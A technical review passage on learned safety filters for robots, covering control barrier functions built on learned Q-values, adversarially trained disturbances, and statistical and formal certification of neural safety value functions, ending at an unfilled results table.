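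Borquez tested this on a simulated car that drives at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles, with random disturbances of up to 0.03 m/s. He ran 100 trials at each of four control cycle lengths, from 0.1 to 0.4 s. With the ordinary threshold, 5 to 11 of each 100 trials were safe, and with the expanded set, 67 to 86 were.

The paper includes a proof that the expanded set guarantees safety, yet up to a third of the runs ended in a collision. Borquez attributes this to the original tube, which he computed for a controller that can change its action at any instant. The fallback in the test had to hold each action for a whole cycle, so it could fail from states that are safe according to the tube. The grid may also have contributed, because its points were 2 cm apart and the car travels only 3 cm in the shortest cycle. Since the value came from a grid, not a neural network, the test shows that late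 switching causes crashes even without learning errors.

A critic trained with a time step equal to the control cycle avoids this mismatch, provided the filter evaluates the proposed action as well as the current state. This filter can still switch back and forth between the two policies at the edge of the safe set, as the exact filter can.

### Limiting how fast the safety value may fall

Both problems become smaller if the filter starts correcting the task action early and increases the correction gradually. A standard tool for this is a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the state that is negative throughout the failure set. Some available action can always keep its value from falling faster than a chosen rate. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) uses the safety value in this way, but its filter needs the equations of motion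 to calculate how an action changes the value.

Oh and colleagues remove the need for equations by using the critic Q(x, u, d), which takes the action and the disturbance as inputs. Their filter, the robust Q-CBF, applies the action u closest to the task action that satisfies

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x)).

The function β sets how much of the current safety value must remain after one step. It is continuous and strictly increasing, with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r for every r ≥ 0. For example, if β(r) = 0.8r, the value may fall by at most a fifth per step. The closer β(r) is to r, the earlier the filter intervenes.

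The table shows what this rule does to the cart moving at 3 m/s when the task policy's proposed action is to coast and each step lasts 0.1 s. The switching filter in the comparison also evaluates the proposed action, so it does not act too late.

| Distance from wall | Safety value | Switching filter | Q-CBF with β(r) = 0.8r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2 m | Coasts | Brakes at 0.02 m/s² |
| 4 m | 1 m | Coasts | Brakes at 1.0 m/s² |
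| 3.5 m | 0.5 m | Coasts | Brakes at 1.5 m/s² |
| 3.2 m | 0.2 m | Brakes at 2 m/s² | Brakes at 1.8 m/s² |
| 3 m | 0 m | Brakes at 2 m/s² | Brakes at 2 m/s² |

To intervene smoothly, the Q-CBF blocks some safe actions that the exact filter would allow. At 4 m, for example, the cart could safely coast for another step, but the Q-CBF forbids it. The filter still protects the whole maximal safe set, so it doesn't rule out any safe state.

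An earlier version without disturbances shows the same trade-off with human drivers. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) had 83 people drive a simulated racing car with a smooth filter, a switching filter or no filter. Both filters used the same critic. The smooth filter intervened more often (30.3 per cent of the driving time, against 19.7 per cent for the switching filter) but changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1). Drivers with the smooth filter reported feeling more in control. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, so the study supports smooth filtering for comfort and a sense of control but does not show that it prevents more crashes.

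### Why a permitted action always remains

A filter that restricts actions must never reach a safe state in which every action is forbidden. Oh and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if V and Q are exact. They define

Q(x, u, d) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) },

the lower of the present safety margin and the safety value of the next state. The Isaacs equation then says that V(x) is the maximum over u of the minimum over d of Q(x, u, d).

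For any state x in the maximal safe set, V(x) ≥ 0. The exact fallback action attains the maximum, so its worst-case Q equals V(x). Since β(r) ≤ r, this value is at least β(V(x)). The fallback action therefore satisfies the condition, so the filter has at least one action to choose from.

If the filter permits an action u, then Q(x, u, d) is at least β(V(x)) for every disturbance d within the bound, and β(V(x)) is at least zero. By definition, Q never exceeds the safety value of the next state, so that value is also at least zero. The next state is therefore in the maximal safe set, where the fallback action is again available, and the same argument applies at every later step.

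The proof holds for every β that meets the conditions, so engineers can tune β for comfort or performance without affecting safety, as long as the values are exact. In the racing study, the researchers chose β(r) = 0.7r after trying the filter themselves.

### A second adversary in place of the minimum

For each action it considers, the filter needs the disturbance that minimises Q. Searching for that disturbance within the search over actions is too slow when the disturbance has many components. The learned adversary could supply a disturbance instead, but, as in the gameplay filter, it may be a poor approximation of the worst case for actions other than the fallback's. A filter that searches for the action closest to the task policy's would tend to find actions for which this approximation is poor.

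Oh and colleagues therefore train a second adversary after the main training. It receives the state and the proposed action and learns to choose the disturbance that minimises the critic's output. Its training data come from many controllers, saved at various stages of several training runs with different random seeds. At runtime, the filter uses this adversary's disturbance instead of minimising over d, so checking an action takes one pass through the adversary and one through the critic.

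If the second adversary misses the worst disturbance, Q comes out too high and the filter becomes too permissive. Oh and colleagues prove only that, if no small change to the adversary's weights would lower Q, an action that passes the check also passes against every adversary with similar weights. As with MAGICS, this result is local, so a very different disturbance could still be worse. The result also concerns the critic's output, not the robot itself. Where the critic is wrong about a disturbance, an adversary trained to minimise the critic's output will repeat the error.

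### What the proof loses when the critic is learned

Suppose the cart's critic is never wrong by more than 0.3 m. If it estimates a safety value of 1 m and β(r) = 0.8r, every permitted action has an estimated Q of at least 0.8 m. The true value is then at least 0.5 m, and the action is safe. If the estimate is 0.2 m, a permitted action needs an estimated Q of only 0.16 m, and the true value may be as low as −0.14 m. An error of this size can therefore let an unsafe action through only near the edge of the safe set.

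This gives a smooth filter a practical advantage, because it slows the approach to the region where errors matter. Engineers can add a buffer by subtracting a constant ε from both the estimated Q and the estimated V before applying the rule. In the example, ε = 0.3 m would ensure that each permitted action leads to a truly safe state, as long as the estimated V is at least 0.3 m. But the critic might estimate the value of that next state to be below ε. The rule would then no longer guarantee that a permitted action is safe, and the proof would no longer ensure that the filter has an action to choose, so safety would depend on the learned fallback. Deep networks also usually have no known error bound that holds in every state.

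The way a filter searches for an action can make it less safe. In the racing study, the researchers first let the filter search the whole control space for the closest action that the critic accepted. This was not safe enough, probably because such a search finds actions whose safety the critic overestimates. They then limited the search to 2,000 points on the line between the driver's action and the fallback's, and failures became very rare. Their final filter therefore relied on both the learned fallback and the learned value.

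Training also replaces the Isaacs equation with its discounted version, whose avoid-only solution is too optimistic even if the network fits it perfectly. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs for exact values do not cover the neural filter. They suggest adding statistical calibration before deployment or simulated matches at runtime. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) introduces two conditions that engineers can verify to prove a learned Q's safety properties.

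### The pendulum test

Oh and colleagues first tested the filter on an inverted pendulum, which has only two state variables, so they could compute the exact safe set on a grid. The pendulum fails when it tilts more than 60 degrees from upright. The learned safe set nearly matched the exact one and was much larger than the safe sets of two hand-designed barrier functions.

An energy calculation with the paper's equations shows that full torque can catch a pendulum passing through upright at up to about 3 radians per second, even against the worst disturbance. The better of the two hand-designed barriers accepts less than 1 radian per second at that position.

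For each filter, Oh and colleagues computed the worst disturbance numerically and simulated 20 runs from near the edge of that filter's own safe set. This is a demanding way to choose the disturbance because it depends on neither the critic nor a learned adversary. All three filters were safe in every run, including the one with a hand-designed barrier that is not valid under the test's torque limit. The test shows that the learned value makes the filter less conservative, but it does not show that any of the three filters is safer than the others.

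### What 100 per cent means in the quadruped test

The second test used a simulated Unitree Go2. A simple task policy steered the robot to the right while an attacker applied forces of up to 50 N anywhere on its torso. A run counted as a failure if any monitored corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100 per cent of runs with the Q-CBF, 38 per cent with the switching filter and 16 per cent with no filter. The switching filter alternated so rapidly between the two policies that the robot made little progress.

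The attacker was the second adversary, the network that the Q-CBF uses to predict the disturbance. So for every action it considered, the filter could evaluate the critic with the push that the attacker would choose in reply. This removes one of the two main sources of error, disturbances that the learned adversary failed to find. The 100 per cent result shows that the critic was accurate enough against this attacker, but it is weak evidence about other attackers. Training a new attacker against the finished filter would be a stronger test. Even against this attacker, 50 safe runs are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

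Another weakness of the comparison is that the switching filter, as Oh and colleagues define it, switches only when the predicted safety value falls below zero, which leaves no room for critic errors. Nguyen and colleagues had tuned a threshold for their critic filter in simulation. Some of the gap between 100 and 38 per cent may therefore come from the missing buffer rather than from switching itself.

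Wu and colleagues used the same kind of filter against opponents other than its own adversary. In the symmetric version of their simulated touchdown game, the robot had no safety violations in 90 per cent of games. Four other task policies, which had trained without the filter, were safe in 65 to 84 per cent of games on their own and in 84 to 92 per cent with the filter. Against a human, the jointly developed policy and filter were safe in 8 of 10 rounds as attacker and 9 of 10 as defender.

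A perfect filter that starts from a safe state would prevent every violation under any task policy. The filter may not have caused all of the remaining failures, since an opponent on a 5.2 by 3 m field may be able to force a collision that no controller could avoid. Still, these figures are a better guide to how well a learned value works in use than the 100 per cent from the first quadruped test.

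### Training a value function for this purpose

A critic can be good enough for a switching filter but useless for a smooth one. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found two reasons for this in robots that work from camera images.

When people can only label images as safe or failed, researchers usually train a classifier on the labels and use its output as the safety margin g. This output is nearly constant on each side of the failure boundary and jumps at the boundary. If every safe state has a value close to 1, every action that leads to a safe state also scores close to 1, so the rule with β rejects nothing until the last moment and the smooth filter behaves like a switch. Nakamura and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the dynamics and the discount factor, the steepness of the value function is at most proportional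 to that of the margin. They therefore penalise steep gradients when they train the margin, which requires no additional labels.

The other reason is the training data. A critic trained mainly on a cautious safety policy has little data on the actions a task policy would take, which a smooth filter must evaluate. Nakamura and colleagues therefore train on actions from both policies. On a robot arm that had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents, the two changes combined with smooth filtering raised the rate of safe task completion to 80 per cent, from 38 per cent with a switching filter. These experiments included no adversarial disturbance.

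*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) argues that even an exact safety value may measure the wrong thing. When g is a distance, V measures how close the robot will come to failure, not how hard a disturbance would have to push to cause one. A cart 3.5 m from the wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s has a safety value of 0.5 m, as does a cart standing still 0.5 m away. Under full braking, a steady push of just over 0.7 m/s² would drive the moving cart into the wall, while the stationary one would need a push of more than 2 m/s².

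In place of V, So and colleagues use the smallest total disturbance effort that would make a fixed fallback fail. They prove that a filter built on the exact effort value withstands every disturbance whose total effort stays below a chosen limit, including short pushes of any strength. A wind that never stops would eventually exceed any limit, so permanent disturbances still need a separate guarantee. In their experiments, the value was again a neural network, and the proofs do not apply to it.

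### Reaching a target and staying there

A filter that only avoids failure can make a task impossible. For example, a quadruped that walks up to a gap may be safest if it never jumps. A reach–avoid value rewards reaching the far side safely but ignores what happens after arrival. The far side includes states in which the robot is about to fall, so the robot may land and then fall over. The gameplay filter avoids this because its designers chose a target set in which a simple controller can keep the robot.

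*Winning a Won Game* (Nguyen et al., 2026) extends the Q-CBF to tasks in which the robot must reach a target and never leave it again, called "strict reach–avoid–stay". The method trains two values, one after the other. With g as the safety margin and ℓ as the target margin, the stay value V_S is the highest level that the controller can keep min{ g, ℓ } at or above forever against the worst disturbance. Where V_S is zero or positive, the robot is in the target and can remain there safely.

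The second value, V_R, is a reach–avoid value that uses these states as its target. Its safety margin is

min{ g, max{ −ℓ, V_S } },

which is negative if the robot has failed, or if it is inside the target in a state where it cannot stay. A robot that lands off balance on the far side therefore counts as having failed at touchdown. The filter applies the Q-CBF rule with V_R until the robot reaches a state in which it can stay, and with V_S from then on.

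Oh and colleagues prove that, when the values are exact, the filter always has a permitted action and the task stays achievable from almost every state where it was initially achievable. The exceptions are states where V_R is exactly zero, which they assume have no volume in the state space. If the robot reaches a state from which it can stay in the target, the filter keeps it there. The theorem does not guarantee that the robot will reach such a state, because a task policy that waits forever at the near side of the gap could satisfy the rule at every step.

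In simulation, a Go2 had to jump a 25 cm gap under forces of up to 30 N. All three filters used the same walking policy and the Q-CBF rule, but each used a different value. An episode counted as a success if the robot crossed the gap, landed safely and stayed safe until the episode ended.

| Value used by the filter | No failure | Reached far side | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid-only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
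| Reach–avoid | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Strict reach–avoid–stay | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 episodes. The new filter was about as safe as the avoid-only filter, with which the robot almost never crossed the gap. Most of the reach–avoid filter's failures came after the robot had reached the far side. The choice of value decides whether the filter helps or hinders the task.

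The attacker again came from the filter's own training procedure, yet the robot failed in 13 per cent of episodes even with the best filter. Some episodes may have started in states where failure was unavoidable, but learning errors could explain these failures too. The physical Go2 also made the jump, although the paper gives no success rate for the hardware.

Oh and colleagues also raced a simulated one-tenth-scale car for two laps with no disturbances. The avoid-only filter finished 98.2 per cent of races without a collision and averaged one lasting overtake per race. The strict reach–avoid–stay filter finished 98.0 per cent without a collision and averaged 9.6 lasting overtakes.

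## The case for certifying the learned safe set before deployment

The safety proofs for value-based filters such as the Q-CBF of Oh and colleagues hold only for exact values, but engineers can measure the error in a learned value before the robot goes into service and shrink the claimed safe set to allow for it. The filter then runs as before with a stricter threshold, so it needs no simulation or set calculation at runtime. Certification may take millions of simulated runs or hours of automated proof, but this work happens offline and doesn't delay the robot. Researchers have estimated the errors from random samples, trained networks whose errors fall mostly on the safe side, and proved bounds that hold in every state.

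### Testing random states

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test a learned safe set as follows.

1. Choose a level δ and claim as safe every state whose learned value is at least δ.
2. Draw N states independently at random from the claimed set.
3. Simulate the learned fallback policy from each state and count the failures, k.
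4. Work out the failure probability ε that the count supports. If it is too high, raise δ and test the smaller set.

Suppose none of the N runs fails. If the fallback really failed from more than a share ε of the claimed states, the chance of drawing N good states in a row would be less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. The engineer chooses a small number β as the acceptable chance of being misled by a lucky draw, and needs

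(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β.

Showing with 99.9 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 per cent requires N to be at least ln 0.001 / ln 0.99 = 687.3, so 688 samples are enough. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, so a quadruped with 36 variables needs the same 688 samples as the cart.

Lowering the risk to 0.1 per cent takes about ten times as many runs, 6,905. The number of runs grows much more slowly as the required confidence rises. At a risk of 1 per cent, 3,666 runs without a failure are enough to reduce β from one in a thousand to 10⁻¹⁶.

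If k of the runs fail, the condition becomes

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With one failure, the engineer needs 920 runs instead of 688 for the same certificate.

Testing several levels in turn raises the chance that one passes by luck. Twenty tests at 99.9 per cent confidence each leave a combined confidence of only about 98 per cent. Lin and Bansal set β, the allowed probability of error in each test, to 10⁻¹⁶, so the chance of error would be negligible even after a thousand tests.

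Lin and Bansal derive the condition in two ways, by scenario optimisation and by conformal prediction. Scenario optimisation finds the best solution that satisfies a random sample of constraints, and bounds how often that solution will violate constraints outside the sample. Conformal prediction, the method behind *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, derives its bound by ranking the errors on test cases. Lin and Bansal prove that the standard form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario problem, so both methods give the same certificate. The conformal derivation also shows that the safe share follows a Beta distribution with mean (N − k)/(N + 1). After 688 safe runs, the mean failure probability is 1 in 689, or about 0.15 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is higher because it has to hold with 99.9 per cent confidence.

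### What failures in the sample cost

An earlier version of the method, *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), corrected the learned value by the same amount everywhere and accepted a set only if the sample contained no failures. One bad region could therefore shrink the safe set across the whole state space. In Lin and Bansal's simulation of three cars that must avoid one another, a system with nine state variables, allowing some failures increased the certified set from 56 to 81 per cent of the state space but lowered the certified share of safe states within it from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent.

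They also retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs, giving most weight to cases where it had been too optimistic. For a rocket that has six state variables and must avoid no-go zones as it lands, no part of the original safe set met a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, but after retraining, 19 per cent of the state space did.

### Which states and disturbances the certificate covers

The certificate applies to a state drawn at random from the claimed set, with the fallback in control for the whole horizon, and not to the states a task policy would reach.

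Lin and Bansal ran their tests without disturbances and left worst-case disturbances to future work. Adding random gusts would not test the worst case, because the gusts largely cancel out. Under random gusts, a cart starting from 2.8 m at 3 m/s would almost certainly pass all 688 runs, although a steady push at full strength would drive it into the wall. Simulating the learned adversary makes the test harder, but the resulting certificate holds only against that adversary.

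### A better network leaves more to certify

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods by using Lin and Bansal's test to measure how much of the state space each method can certify at a risk of 1 per cent.

Feng and colleagues' method avoids training the controller and the adversary against each other. It starts at the end of the horizon, where the safety value equals the safety margin, and works backward through short windows of time. Once a window's network is accurate, the method freezes it and uses it as the starting point for the preceding window. To find the best control, it tries each input at its upper and lower limits, simulates one step, and keeps the setting that leads to the higher safety value. For the disturbance, it keeps the setting that leads to the lower value. Two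 policies then learn to imitate these choices. Testing only the limits requires dynamics in which each input acts linearly, and even then Feng and colleagues note that it does not give the exact optimum in discrete time.

On a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables that has to fly through a gate, the method classified 3.73 per cent of the state space as safe, and 3.65 per cent of the space passed the test. These shares are small because failure is unavoidable from most random starting states, for example because the drone is bound to break a speed limit as it falls. ISAACS classified 68 per cent as safe, but none of it passed, and its policy failed from every test state. Feng and colleagues tuned the competing methods themselves, and ISAACS works on real quadrupeds, so its score of zero suggests that the setup didn't suit it.

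On networks of linked variables with 40 and 80 dimensions, where the exact solution is known, the learned value wrongly accepted 2.3 and 2.1 per cent of the states that cannot reach the target, and wrongly rejected almost none of those that can. ISAACS wrongly accepted 23 and 26 per cent. These dimensions are impressive for a neural value function, but the benchmark can be split into simple parts and tests control without an adversary. The error rates, like the certificate, are also averages over random states.

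### Calibrating an ensemble of filters

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, applied conformal prediction to a complete filter, including the switch between task policy and fallback. They ran the uncalibrated filter 10,000 times, picked one state at random from each run, and simulated the fallback from there. The learned value minus the value the fallback achieved is the network's overestimate. They subtracted the 94th percentile of these overestimates from the learned value and switched to the fallback when the result reached zero.

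The test was a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with ten state variables. The filtered car had to pass one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one, and both of those vehicles drove straight at constant speed. Tabbara and colleagues trained five value functions that differed only in their random starting weights. The ensemble passes the task action if at least one corrected value is positive, and otherwise uses the fallback of the model with the highest corrected value.

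| Controller | Runs with a violation, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 23 |
| Worst single model | 11 |
| Best single model | 1 |
| Ensemble, choosing a fallback at every step | 2 |
| Ensemble, keeping the first fallback chosen | 3 |

The ensemble performed almost as well as its best member, without anyone needing to know in advance which member that was. But its guarantee is no stronger, because it uses the highest of five corrected values. Each value may be too high 6 per cent of the time, so at least one of them could be too high up to 30 per cent of the time.

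The worst model had the largest safety correction, so its filter switched to the fallback far from any danger, in states that were rare in the fallback's training. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that this caused the extra violations. A stricter threshold makes a filter safer only if the fallback can handle the states where it then takes over.

The correction also changes which states the filter visits, so the calibration states no longer represent those it will visit in use. Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second certificate. They draw starting states from the distribution expected in use, run the finished filter from each one to the end, and count the failures. Lin and Bansal's formula then applies to whole runs. With two failures in 50 runs, the ensemble's true failure rate could be as high as just over 12 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so a useful certificate would need many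 more runs.

### Learning a value that errs on the safe side

If a learned function W lies at or below the true safety value V everywhere, every state with W ≥ 0 also has V ≥ 0. The claimed safe set then lies inside the maximal safe set. Nobody needs to know V to establish this. It is enough that, wherever W ≥ 0,

W(x) ≤ g(x) and W(x) ≤ max over u, min over d, of W(f(x, u, d)).

The second condition means that some action keeps W from falling, whatever the disturbance does. A controller that always takes such an action keeps W at or above zero, so by the first condition the safety margin g is never negative. Mathematicians call a function with these properties a subsolution.

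For the cart, the distance to the wall minus v²/2 is a subsolution. It corresponds to a net braking deceleration of 1 m/s², which the cart can exceed even in the worst case. It is conservative, requiring 4.5 m at 3 m/s when 3 m is enough. The distance minus v²/4 corresponds to 2 m/s² and fails the second condition, because a full-strength push makes its value fall even under full braking.

DeepReach, a widely used method that trains a network on the continuous-time Isaacs equation, penalises errors in both directions equally. In a pursuit game between two aircraft with six state variables, its value was too high in about half of all states. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, change the training so that the network aims for a subsolution:

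- **The output cannot exceed the margin.** The network's output N enters as V = g − τ · softplus(N), where τ is the time left and softplus is a function that is always positive. The first condition therefore holds for every possible set of weights.
- **The loss is one-sided.** Training penalises the network wherever the second condition, in its continuous-time form, fails or holds by less than a small margin ε.
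- **A further term keeps the set large.** Without it, the network can satisfy both conditions by calling every state unsafe.

Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this modified problem lies below the true value by at most ετ. For the trained network, they prove only the first condition, and training merely encourages the second. In tests on the aircraft game, the learned value was at or below the true value in 96 per cent of states in the three-variable version and 99 per cent in the six-variable version. Without the further term, the network called every state unsafe, and the aircraft collided in 35 per cent of runs, against 18 per cent with no filter. The filter's fallback steers by the slope of the value function, and in that case the slope presumably contained no useful information.

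The table shows how often the filtered system collided and, after the stroke, how often the filter intervened.

| System | State variables | Adversary | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | Yes | 26.5% | 8.3% / 9.4% | 4.7% / 8.8% |
| Two aircraft, separate positions | 6 | Yes | 18.2% | 11.8% / 6.9% | 9.6% / 7.1% |
| Three cars | 9 | No | 15.5% | 12.6% / 5.2% | 4.2% / 5.2% |
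| Quadrotor and a cylinder | 13 | No | 8.5% | 8.1% / 0.6% | 5.2% / 1.4% |

Collisions may have been unavoidable from some starting states, so even a perfect filter might not have prevented them all. ConDR had the fewest collisions on every system and intervened noticeably more often only on the quadrotor. Raising DeepReach's threshold does not achieve the same result with as few interventions. From safe starts in the three-variable game, ConDR avoided every collision against a pursuer that flew straight at its target. The competing methods matched this only with 60 to 80 per cent more interventions.

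Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, also train towards a subsolution, but use one network for many obstacle layouts. They prove that, without a disturbance, a function that satisfies the usual equation at almost every point can be too high but never too low. They therefore train the network to make the claimed set as large as the one-sided condition allows.

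On a simulated car with three state variables, Jang and Xiao's method labelled no unsafe state as safe, except within the reference grid's margin of error, and caused no collisions in nine kinds of layout. It failed only in crowded scenes with more obstacles than the network can take as input. On a quadrotor with ten variables, 0.004 to 0.16 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The network was most conservative among dense obstacles, where it classified only 79 per cent of a reference set of safe states as safe. None of these tests included a disturbance, and Jang and Xiao say they do not claim formal soundness.

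### Formal bounds on the error

A formal bound covers every state in a region, so it does not depend on how anyone draws samples. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, start from a theorem about the error in the equation itself. If the learned value misses the condition at the end of the horizon by at most ε₁ and the differential equation by at most ε₂ everywhere, it differs from the true value by at most

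ε₁ + ε₂ × (time left).

A filter can then accept only states whose learned value exceeds this bound. Solanki and colleagues establish ε₁ and ε₂ with a solver that either finds a state where the limit fails or proves that none exists. If it finds one, they retrain the network around that state and try again.

Their worked example has two state variables, position and speed, like the cart, and a network with 16 neurons. The solver certified an error of 0.30 in 23 minutes and an error of 0.243 in 92 minutes. At 0.219 it found a counterexample, and retraining could not remove it. An error of 0.243 is large in this problem because the function that defines the starting set goes no lower than −0.5. The theorem allows for an adversarial disturbance, but the example has none.

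Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify the claimed safe set instead of bounding the distance from the true value. They check that every state in the set is outside the failure set, and that from each of these states some control policy can keep the system in the set. These two properties are weaker than the subsolution conditions, because the learned value may fall as long as it stays at or above zero. They succeeded on nine control tasks, all without disturbances. They found that verifying even a fairly small network for a four-variable system can take over two hours, and that repeated correction sometimes shrank the safe set to nothing. They report that most earlier methods of this kind handled fewer than four state variables, with up to eight for systems of a special form.

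Adding both an adversary and random noise makes the problem even harder. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) derives bounds for that case and fully certifies a game with one state variable. Gim, Yang and Kim also trained networks for systems with three, four and ten variables, but did not certify them. They stress that neither a low training loss nor the largest error found in a sample is enough for a certificate.

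Formal bounds are the only offline certificates that an adversary cannot get around, but methods for computing them are still far from handling the 36 variables of a quadruped.

### When the robot does not visit random states

The main objection to a statistical certificate is that robots don't visit states at random. A switching filter hands over to the fallback at the edge of the claimed safe set, where the learned value is most likely to have the wrong sign. If 1 per cent of the certified states are unsafe and all of them lie along that edge, a large share of handovers could fail even though the certificate is correct. An adversary can cause more failures by pushing the robot towards those states.

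A region that takes up a small share of the volume can also be easy to reach. In nine dimensions, a box with one hundred-thousandth of the volume of the state space can span 28 per cent of the range of every variable. Lin and Bansal's strictest certificate for the three cars would allow a bad region of about that volume.

The results for *ConDR* show that the rate of misclassified states can be much lower than the rate of collisions. In the six-variable aircraft game, the network misclassified only 0.06 per cent of unsafe states as safe. Yet 7.8 per cent of runs ended in a collision when the aircraft started from states that the exact solution confirms as safe and a learned adversary controlled the pursuer. In the three-variable version of the game, the collision rate was 0.4 per cent. Late switching or poor steering by the fallback may have caused some of these collisions, but a count of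 misclassified states would miss those faults too.

Tabbara and colleagues' second certificate answers part of the objection. It counts failures over whole runs of the finished filter, so it accounts for how the task policy and the filter steer the system together. However, it holds only for the task policy, distribution of starting states and disturbances used in the test. A new task policy needs a new certificate, which removes much of the appeal of a filter meant to work with any task policy. An adversary that was absent from the test runs can still defeat the filter.

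Another response is to search for bad states instead of relying on random sampling. Jang and Xiao's network takes as input only the obstacles near the robot, at most six at a time, which reduces all possible scenes to one bounded space of local layouts. During training, they search that space for the worst violations and replay them. Yang and colleagues search along the edge of the claimed safe set, where random sampling is inefficient, before they call the solver. Both methods remove errors that a random test would probably miss. But failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists, and Yang and colleagues warn that counterexamples become extremely sparse in high dimensions.

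A certificate can also cover a small neighbourhood instead of the whole safe set. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) describes a method that learns a reach–avoid value and then certifies the neighbourhoods of particular states. If the robot is in or about to enter those states, their rarity in a random sample no longer matters. But engineers seldom know these states in advance, so much of the certification would have to happen during operation, as the computation does when a filter propagates reachable sets.

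## Does the learned adversary find the worst case?

A filter that checks actions with a simulated match relies on the learned adversary every time it accepts one, and the critic also learned its values from that adversary's attacks. Hsu and colleagues use reachable sets to avoid this dependence, because a weak adversary, unlike a weak controller, can make a filter pass a fatal action. The dependence may matter little if training nearly always finds the worst disturbance, but convergence theory guarantees only an adversary that no small change would improve. Experiments can help when researchers know the true worst case or keep searching for a disturbance worse than the one the adversary found.

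### The race car and its exact solution

The simulated race car in *ISAACS* has five state variables, few enough to solve the problem on a grid of about 91 million cells. For each cell, the grid gives the true safety value, the best control and the worst disturbance. Hsu and colleagues evaluated the critic in every cell. They also simulated the learned controller from every cell, both against the exact worst disturbance and against the learned adversary.

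| Error | Rate | Share of which states |
|---|---|---|
| The critic calls an unsafe state safe | 1.4% | Not stated |
| The critic calls a safe state unsafe | 20.4% | Not stated |
| The learned controller fails against the exact worst disturbance | 10.4% | States where the exact controller stays safe |
| The simulated match predicts safety, but the controller fails | 12% | States where the learned controller fails against the exact worst disturbance |

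Hsu and colleagues plot these errors for one slice of the grid, in which the car drives along the road at 1 m/s with its wheels almost straight. They don't say whether the percentages describe that slice or the whole grid.

The 10.4 per cent measures the controller's weakness, which on its own would only make a filter cautious. The adversary's weakness is more dangerous. In 12 per cent of the states where the controller fails, the car survives the simulated match, so a filter that relied on the match could let the task policy drive the car into those states.

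The critic's 1.4 per cent and the match's 12 per cent do not show which is safer, because the critic's figure has no stated denominator. Suppose the controller fails from 100 of 1,000 states. The match then wrongly clears 12 of those 100. The critic wrongly clears 14 if its figure is a share of all 1,000 states, but only one or two if it is a share of the unsafe states.

Even the exact disturbance may not be the worst one for the learned controller, because the grid computes it as the best reply to a perfect controller. If the learned controller steers badly to the left in some state, a push that exploits this might do more harm than the grid's push. The learned controller may therefore fail from more than 10.4 per cent of the safe states. The number of states that the match wrongly clears could also be higher, though the 12 per cent could rise or fall because its denominator would grow too.

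### From missed states to crashes

Hsu and colleagues then tested complete filters on the car, with the exact disturbance as the attacker. They chose 395 starting states from which the unfiltered task policy fails but the learned fallback survives that attacker. The filter with reachable sets kept the car safe in every run when it checked 50 steps ahead. The filter with simulated matches kept the car safe in 99 per cent of runs. The filter that used the sign of the critic's value did so in 94 per cent, and raising the critic's threshold to 0.05 increased that to 100 per cent.

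The match filter failed in runs from about 4 of the 395 starting states, and the critic filter without a threshold failed in runs from about 24. The match filter therefore failed in only 1 per cent of runs, despite a miss rate of 12 per cent. One likely reason is that every run began in a state from which the fallback could survive, so the car was in danger only if the task policy later drove it into a state that the match wrongly clears.

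The 99 per cent is a good result, but the attacker was not trained against the filter. A disturbance that is worst for a perfect controller is not especially likely to push the car towards the states where the match is wrong, but an attacker trained against the filter would learn to push it there.

Hsu and colleagues take the robustness of controllers trained with larger disturbance bounds as a sign that the learned adversary approximates the worst case. This robustness shows that the adversary is useful for training. A runtime check needs a more reliable adversary, because missing a single attack can let a fatal action through.

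### A new attacker for each controller

Grid methods cannot compute the worst disturbance for a quadruped with 36 state variables, so Nguyen and colleagues froze each finished controller and used reinforcement learning to train a new adversary to defeat it. They applied what they call the "bespoke ultimate stress test" to four controllers: the learned fallback alone, the walking task policy alone, the gameplay filter and the critic filter. Each adversary then played each controller in 1,000 simulated games, with the same starting states for every pairing. The table shows the share of games without a failure. The last column gives the results for two kinds of random disturbance, one drawn from the whole permitted range and one from its extreme points.

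| Controller | Attacker trained against the fallback | Attacker trained against the task policy | Attacker trained against the gameplay filter | Attacker trained against the critic filter | Random disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
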